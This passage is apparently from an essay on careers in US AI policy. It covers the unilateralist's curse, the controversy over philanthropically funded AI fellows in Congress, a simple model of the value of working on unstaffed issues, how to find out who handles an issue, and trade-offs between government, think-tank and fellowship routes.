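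The figures depend on people making their mistakes independently. If all 20 relied on the same article, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that anybody acted would be closer to 5%.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

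Their remedy is for people in this position to become less willing to act alone. They can talk to the others who could act, follow existing rules, ask how a majority of the group would vote, or demand stronger evidence. In one version of the model, the only person able to act should go ahead whenever they estimate that the benefit is above zero. If four people could act, each should wait until their estimate is about as large as the typical error in such estimates.

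Bostrom and colleagues admit that this rule might have prevented a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that those who defied it, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, have mostly done good. But a list of heroes has the same weakness as a list of successful outsiders, because people may remember mainly the acts that turned out well. The post is more convincing when it says that anyone urging restraint should point to a specific harm.

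Much of what outsiders do in policy is less exposed to the curse, because somebody else has to agree. Marshall could have ignored Matheny's email, Kratsios could have hired another writer, and governments could have kept selling the machines. By contrast, someone who publishes a way to get dangerous DNA past a manufacturer's checks needs nobody's agreement. A memo leaves the decision with the official, but it still carries some risk if the official knows little about the subject and has nobody else to ask.

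### Who pays for the help?

That concern was behind a dispute over AI advisers in 2023. In October, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that runs a fellowship for people with technical expertise. Three senators leading on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, described this as covert influence.

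The critics had two main complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, worried that the network would shift attention from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation, to speculative future dangers. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in Anthropic. Some people in the network wanted the government to license advanced AI, which Raji thought would protect the leading companies from competition.

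Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said it did not select people for their belief in long-term risks or steer them to particular offices. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that its grant to OpenAI was for safety work and was not an investment. Moskovitz said any profits from Anthropic would go to charity.

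Horizon's reply is a little less convincing about the fellowship's early days. Open Philanthropy said in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said it valued ideological diversity. None of the critics Politico quoted, however, pointed to a provision that a fellow had changed to suit a funder. They had good reason to ask for fuller disclosure, but they did not show that the fellows had done anything improper.

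The same foundation also provided nearly all of CSET's money and gave more than $15 million in 2023 to RAND, which Matheny then ran. People at all three organisations may have reached similar views for good reasons. But an official who hears the same warning from a CSET analyst, a RAND researcher and a Horizon fellow shouldn't count it as three fully independent opinions.

Both sides agreed that Congress and the agencies were badly short of technical staff. Zwetsloot said government would ideally have its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it. He also said he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would eventually become unnecessary.

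## How should the advice change a career decision?

For a newcomer choosing an issue, the advice is more useful than knowing that there is a general shortage of technical staff, because it points towards neglected issues. The first person to work on an issue can choose the most valuable task, while someone who arrives after twenty others has to find something they have missed.

### The first person and the twenty-first

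Suppose, for illustration, that n people working on an issue together produce ln(1 + n) units of value, where ln is the natural logarithm. The real curve could look quite different. Under this formula, each new person adds value, but less than the one before. The first person adds ln 2, or about 0.69 units. The twenty-first adds ln 22 − ln 21, or about 0.05 units, roughly a fifteenth as much.

A newcomer usually can't tell which of these people they would be. If they think there is a 20% chance that nobody is working on the issue and an 80% chance that 20 people already are, their expected gain is 0.2 × 0.69 + 0.8 × 0.05, or about 0.18. Nearly four fifths of that comes from the case where nobody is working on it, even though that case is much less likely.

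So it is worth finding out first whether anyone is working on the issue. Imagine that the newcomer could instead join six people on another issue, where a seventh would add 0.13. Without checking, they should choose the first issue, since its expected gain of 0.18 is higher. If they check, they can take up the first issue only if it is unstaffed and otherwise join the six, which raises their expected gain to about 0.25, roughly 40% more. Even if they initially think there is only a 5% chance that nobody is on the issue, and so would join the six by default, checking raises their expected gain from 0.13 to 0.16. Asking around takes a few weeks, which is little time compared with the years they could spend in the wrong job.

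Some work doesn't follow this curve. One person can write a good memo but can't run a testing programme for frontier models, so on some issues the fourth person may add more than the first.

Counting the people who work on an issue can also mislead, because there may be plenty of them but none with a particular skill. Eoin Mulgrew of 10 Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, gave an example in a conference talk, *Rewiring the State* (AI Engineer, 2026). The Cabinet Office was preparing to pay outside lawyers £1.5 million to analyse the UK statute book. Instead, one engineer spent a couple of weeks with the in-house lawyers and built a tool that let them do the analysis themselves and repeat it whenever the law changed.

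### How to check

Matheny's rule of thumb was to spend a few days looking for whoever is working on a problem. This works well in scientific research, where people publish, but less well in government, where much of what officials know isn't written down. A newcomer can start with documents but will also have to talk to people.

80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* advises asking whether an office controls money or rules directly, or can reliably influence those that do. The laws and budgets an office is responsible for are fairly easy to look up, but its informal influence is much harder to learn about. Budgets at least give a sense of scale. According to 80,000 Hours, federal departments spent about $11 billion on autonomous military applications in 2024 and $69 million on national AI research institutes.

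Job descriptions are better evidence than a budget of whether anyone is working on a particular question. If an agency is advertising a post with the issue as its main duty, somebody will probably be working on it soon. Hearing records can help too, because members of Congress sometimes ask officials who is responsible for an issue, and a vague answer may mean that nobody is.

After that, the best people to ask are officials in neighbouring posts and people who have recently left those posts. To find out who handles the promises that AI companies made at the White House in September, for example, a newcomer could ask someone at CAISI, someone in the national cyber director's office and a congressional staffer the same question: who would sign a letter telling a company that it had broken its promise? If all three name the same official, that official is the next person to talk to. If they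 give three different names, probably nobody is in charge of the issue, and it may need someone to bring the offices together more than it needs another analyst. If none of them can think of anyone, there may well be nobody working on it.

Someone considering the job may also want to ask whether anyone has tried before, and why they stopped. If the last person simply moved to another department, that is encouraging. If the lawyers decided the office had no authority to act, the newcomer needs a different plan.

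Checking whether an issue is unstaffed can take many conversations, but it needn't add much to an ordinary job search, because the same conversations can serve both purposes. *AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 guide from 80,000 Hours, puts the number at 20 to 30 for someone entering a new part of Washington or working out which role would suit them.

Other people may also have filled a gap since it was pointed out. Collins told Wiblin and Harris in 2023 that it would be "invaluable" for someone to document how to get things done in Washington, especially for people arriving from the technology industry. The Horizon Institute now runs a website with more than 100 guides to working in US AI policy. Anyone who took up Collins's suggestion today without checking for existing guides would find that others had already done much of the work.

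### Choosing a route

Going by 80,000 Hours' two guides, the main routes compare roughly like this:

| Route | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| White House office | Close to the president, with influence across government | Short, intense posts that few people get early in their careers |
| Federal department or agency | Direct control of rules, money or testing | Slow hiring, and a long wait for influence in junior civil service jobs |
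| Congressional staff | Few formal requirements and fast promotion | Partisan, with too many subjects to concentrate on one |
| State government | Faster decisions and less competition for jobs | Congress can often override state law |
| Think tank | Time to study one subject in depth | Distance from the people who decide |
| Fellowship | A way around ordinary hiring, with training and contacts | Strong competition for places |

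Someone who has found an unstaffed issue faces a trade-off, because an official has more power than an outsider but less freedom to choose what to work on. A congressional staffer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, but may start by answering phones. A think tank researcher can spend a year on one neglected question and then find that nobody acts on the answer. Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, said that if think tanks were judged by whether governments adopt their policies, "most would probably fail most of the time."

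Writing publicly seems a sensible first step on an issue that may have nobody working on it. A newcomer can start without a job or anyone's permission, and if the right people read the writing, the newcomer will soon hear from anyone already working on the issue. 80,000 Hours recommends public writing as a way to become known, and it is how the incoming administration found Dean Ball.

Many government jobs are partisan, and even a past donation can shut someone out of roles under the other party. These jobs are also insecure. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted only days as CAISI director in April. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration (NDTV). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder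 account, in which Burns was still completing the paperwork to join when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead.

80,000 Hours lists a job at an AI company among the credentials that can help someone get into policy. Burns's case suggests that the same job can also lead to them losing a post.

The third drawback is the risk of making things worse. A bad law is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report. 80,000 Hours warns that someone working on AI policy in government might tie AI safety to one political camp, hold back technology that would have done a lot of good, or give the impression that officials are managing a risk when they aren't. The last risk is especially relevant here, because if a newcomer takes a post with an impressive title and no power, other people may conclude that somebody is handling the issue and leave it alone.

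People already in government must instead decide whether to stay. In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor*, from February 2025, a federal employee with almost four years in AI policy asked whether to stay under the new administration. The adviser leaned towards staying if the job was bearable, because few federal staff understood AI well and the shortage might get worse. The adviser suggested think tanks as a fallback, though other departing officials might be applying to them too. By the same reasoning, an experienced official's departure can leave nobody in government working on an issue.

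### Why posts fill up while issues stay empty

Government may be hard to join even if nobody there is working on an issue. Mulgrew, who runs a fellowship that brings outside engineers into the British government, told AI Engineer's conference that about 0.7% to 0.8% of applicants succeed. That rate may not apply to other government jobs, because the fellowship offers engineering placements rather than policy posts and pays close to market rates, which ordinary government jobs often don't. Strong applicants also have better odds than the average one.

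A thousand people may compete for eight places on a well-known programme while nobody applies to work on an issue that has no programme. This is because people apply for posts, and a post exists only once somebody has noticed an issue and found money for it. An unstaffed issue usually has no vacancy to advertise.

Competition also reduces a successful applicant's counterfactual impact, because the runner-up would otherwise have taken the place and might have done nearly as well. The applicant is likely to make more difference by using the place to start something the runner-up wouldn't have. Some of Mulgrew's fellows did this. Early fellows helped to set up the cybersecurity work at what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Harry Coppock, led work on Inspect, the institute's software for testing AI models. Other fellows made up much of the first technical team at the Incubator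 for AI, which builds AI tools for public services.

A job unrelated to AI can also lead to work in AI policy. 80,000 Hours advises people early in their careers not to insist on AI roles, because in other jobs they will also gain contacts and learn how policy works. It also thinks people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy.

### Temperament and clearances

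Collins advised anyone thinking of moving from technology into policy to ask people in the nearest equivalent job what they do all day. Someone who loves theoretical discussions about computer science and hates "wrangling people in bureaucracies" into big meetings to reach consensus will probably be unhappy in policy. Wiblin worried that many people who flourish in AI laboratories would have "crashed and burned" in Washington. Collins agreed that the concern was real but said it had put off more people than it should have. He thought a reasonable number could have taken either path.

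Much of the job is learning things that nobody has written down, and a person who finds this intolerable may do better at a think tank.

Security clearances matter even for work that isn't secret. Nearly all senior officials have them, so the meetings and briefing papers closest to their decisions often include classified material, even when the decision doesn't depend on it. A first job that comes with a clearance therefore makes the next job easier to get. Getting a clearance can take more than a year, and applicants have to list their foreign travel and contacts. Collins found the definition of a "contact" vague. Listing too many creates needless work and listing too few breaks the law, so he recommended paying a lawyer for an hour.

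### People, ideas or political will?

Some people who lobby governments about AI think it is a mistake to look for issues that nobody is working on. They argue that officials already have a long list of sensible, fairly cheap measures but lack the will to adopt them. They give the example of screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, which experts have recommended for years but which, according to the lobbyists, no country required as of mid-2026. They expect that another analyst would mostly produce reports that nobody reads. They think a newcomer should instead try to persuade the people who make the decisions, and expect to need many meetings with each of them.

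Controls on chipmaking machines are poorly enforced, and in May Trump decided not to sign the order on CAISI's mandate. Both facts give this argument some support.

Political will is not enough either. 80,000 Hours gives the example of opioids. American voters broadly supported federal action, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018. But those laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which continued through 2022.

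People who work quietly with officials agree that political will matters, but they say that much of it forms out of public view, through private memos and small changes to drafts. In their experience, newcomers with technical backgrounds tend to arrive with a prepared warning and deliver it regardless of what the official is working on. That can work in a legislature with hundreds of members to try, but it is riskier in an executive branch where three or four people make the decision and all know each other. People who work this way recommend helping with whatever the official needs that month, so that the official later asks for advice on the larger question.

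Collins similarly suggested that someone who wants safer AI could present leadership in safety as a source of national prestige in the competition with China. He described this as being willing to "cheapen yourself a little bit", and said not to take it too far.

Advising officials privately has its own problems. Outsiders can't correct a bad memo they never see, and an adviser who depends on access has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. That access may also disappear at the next election, and public campaigns may be the reason an official agreed to meet the adviser. Advisers and campaigners are both largely describing their own work, and it is very hard to show what would have happened without either group.

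Political will can also change suddenly. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. When Covid arrived, people who had spent years on biosecurity quickly became sought-after advisers. 80,000 Hours warns that people who switch to an issue only once it becomes urgent may be too late to have much influence. So it can make sense to prepare a proposal that nobody will sign this year, especially if nobody else is preparing one.

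A newcomer can find out what an issue lacks by asking officials what they would do if a good proposal arrived tomorrow. If they would use it and nobody is writing one, the issue needs an analyst. If they already have several good proposals they aren't using, it probably needs a campaigner, or a staffer to a politician who is willing to take one up.
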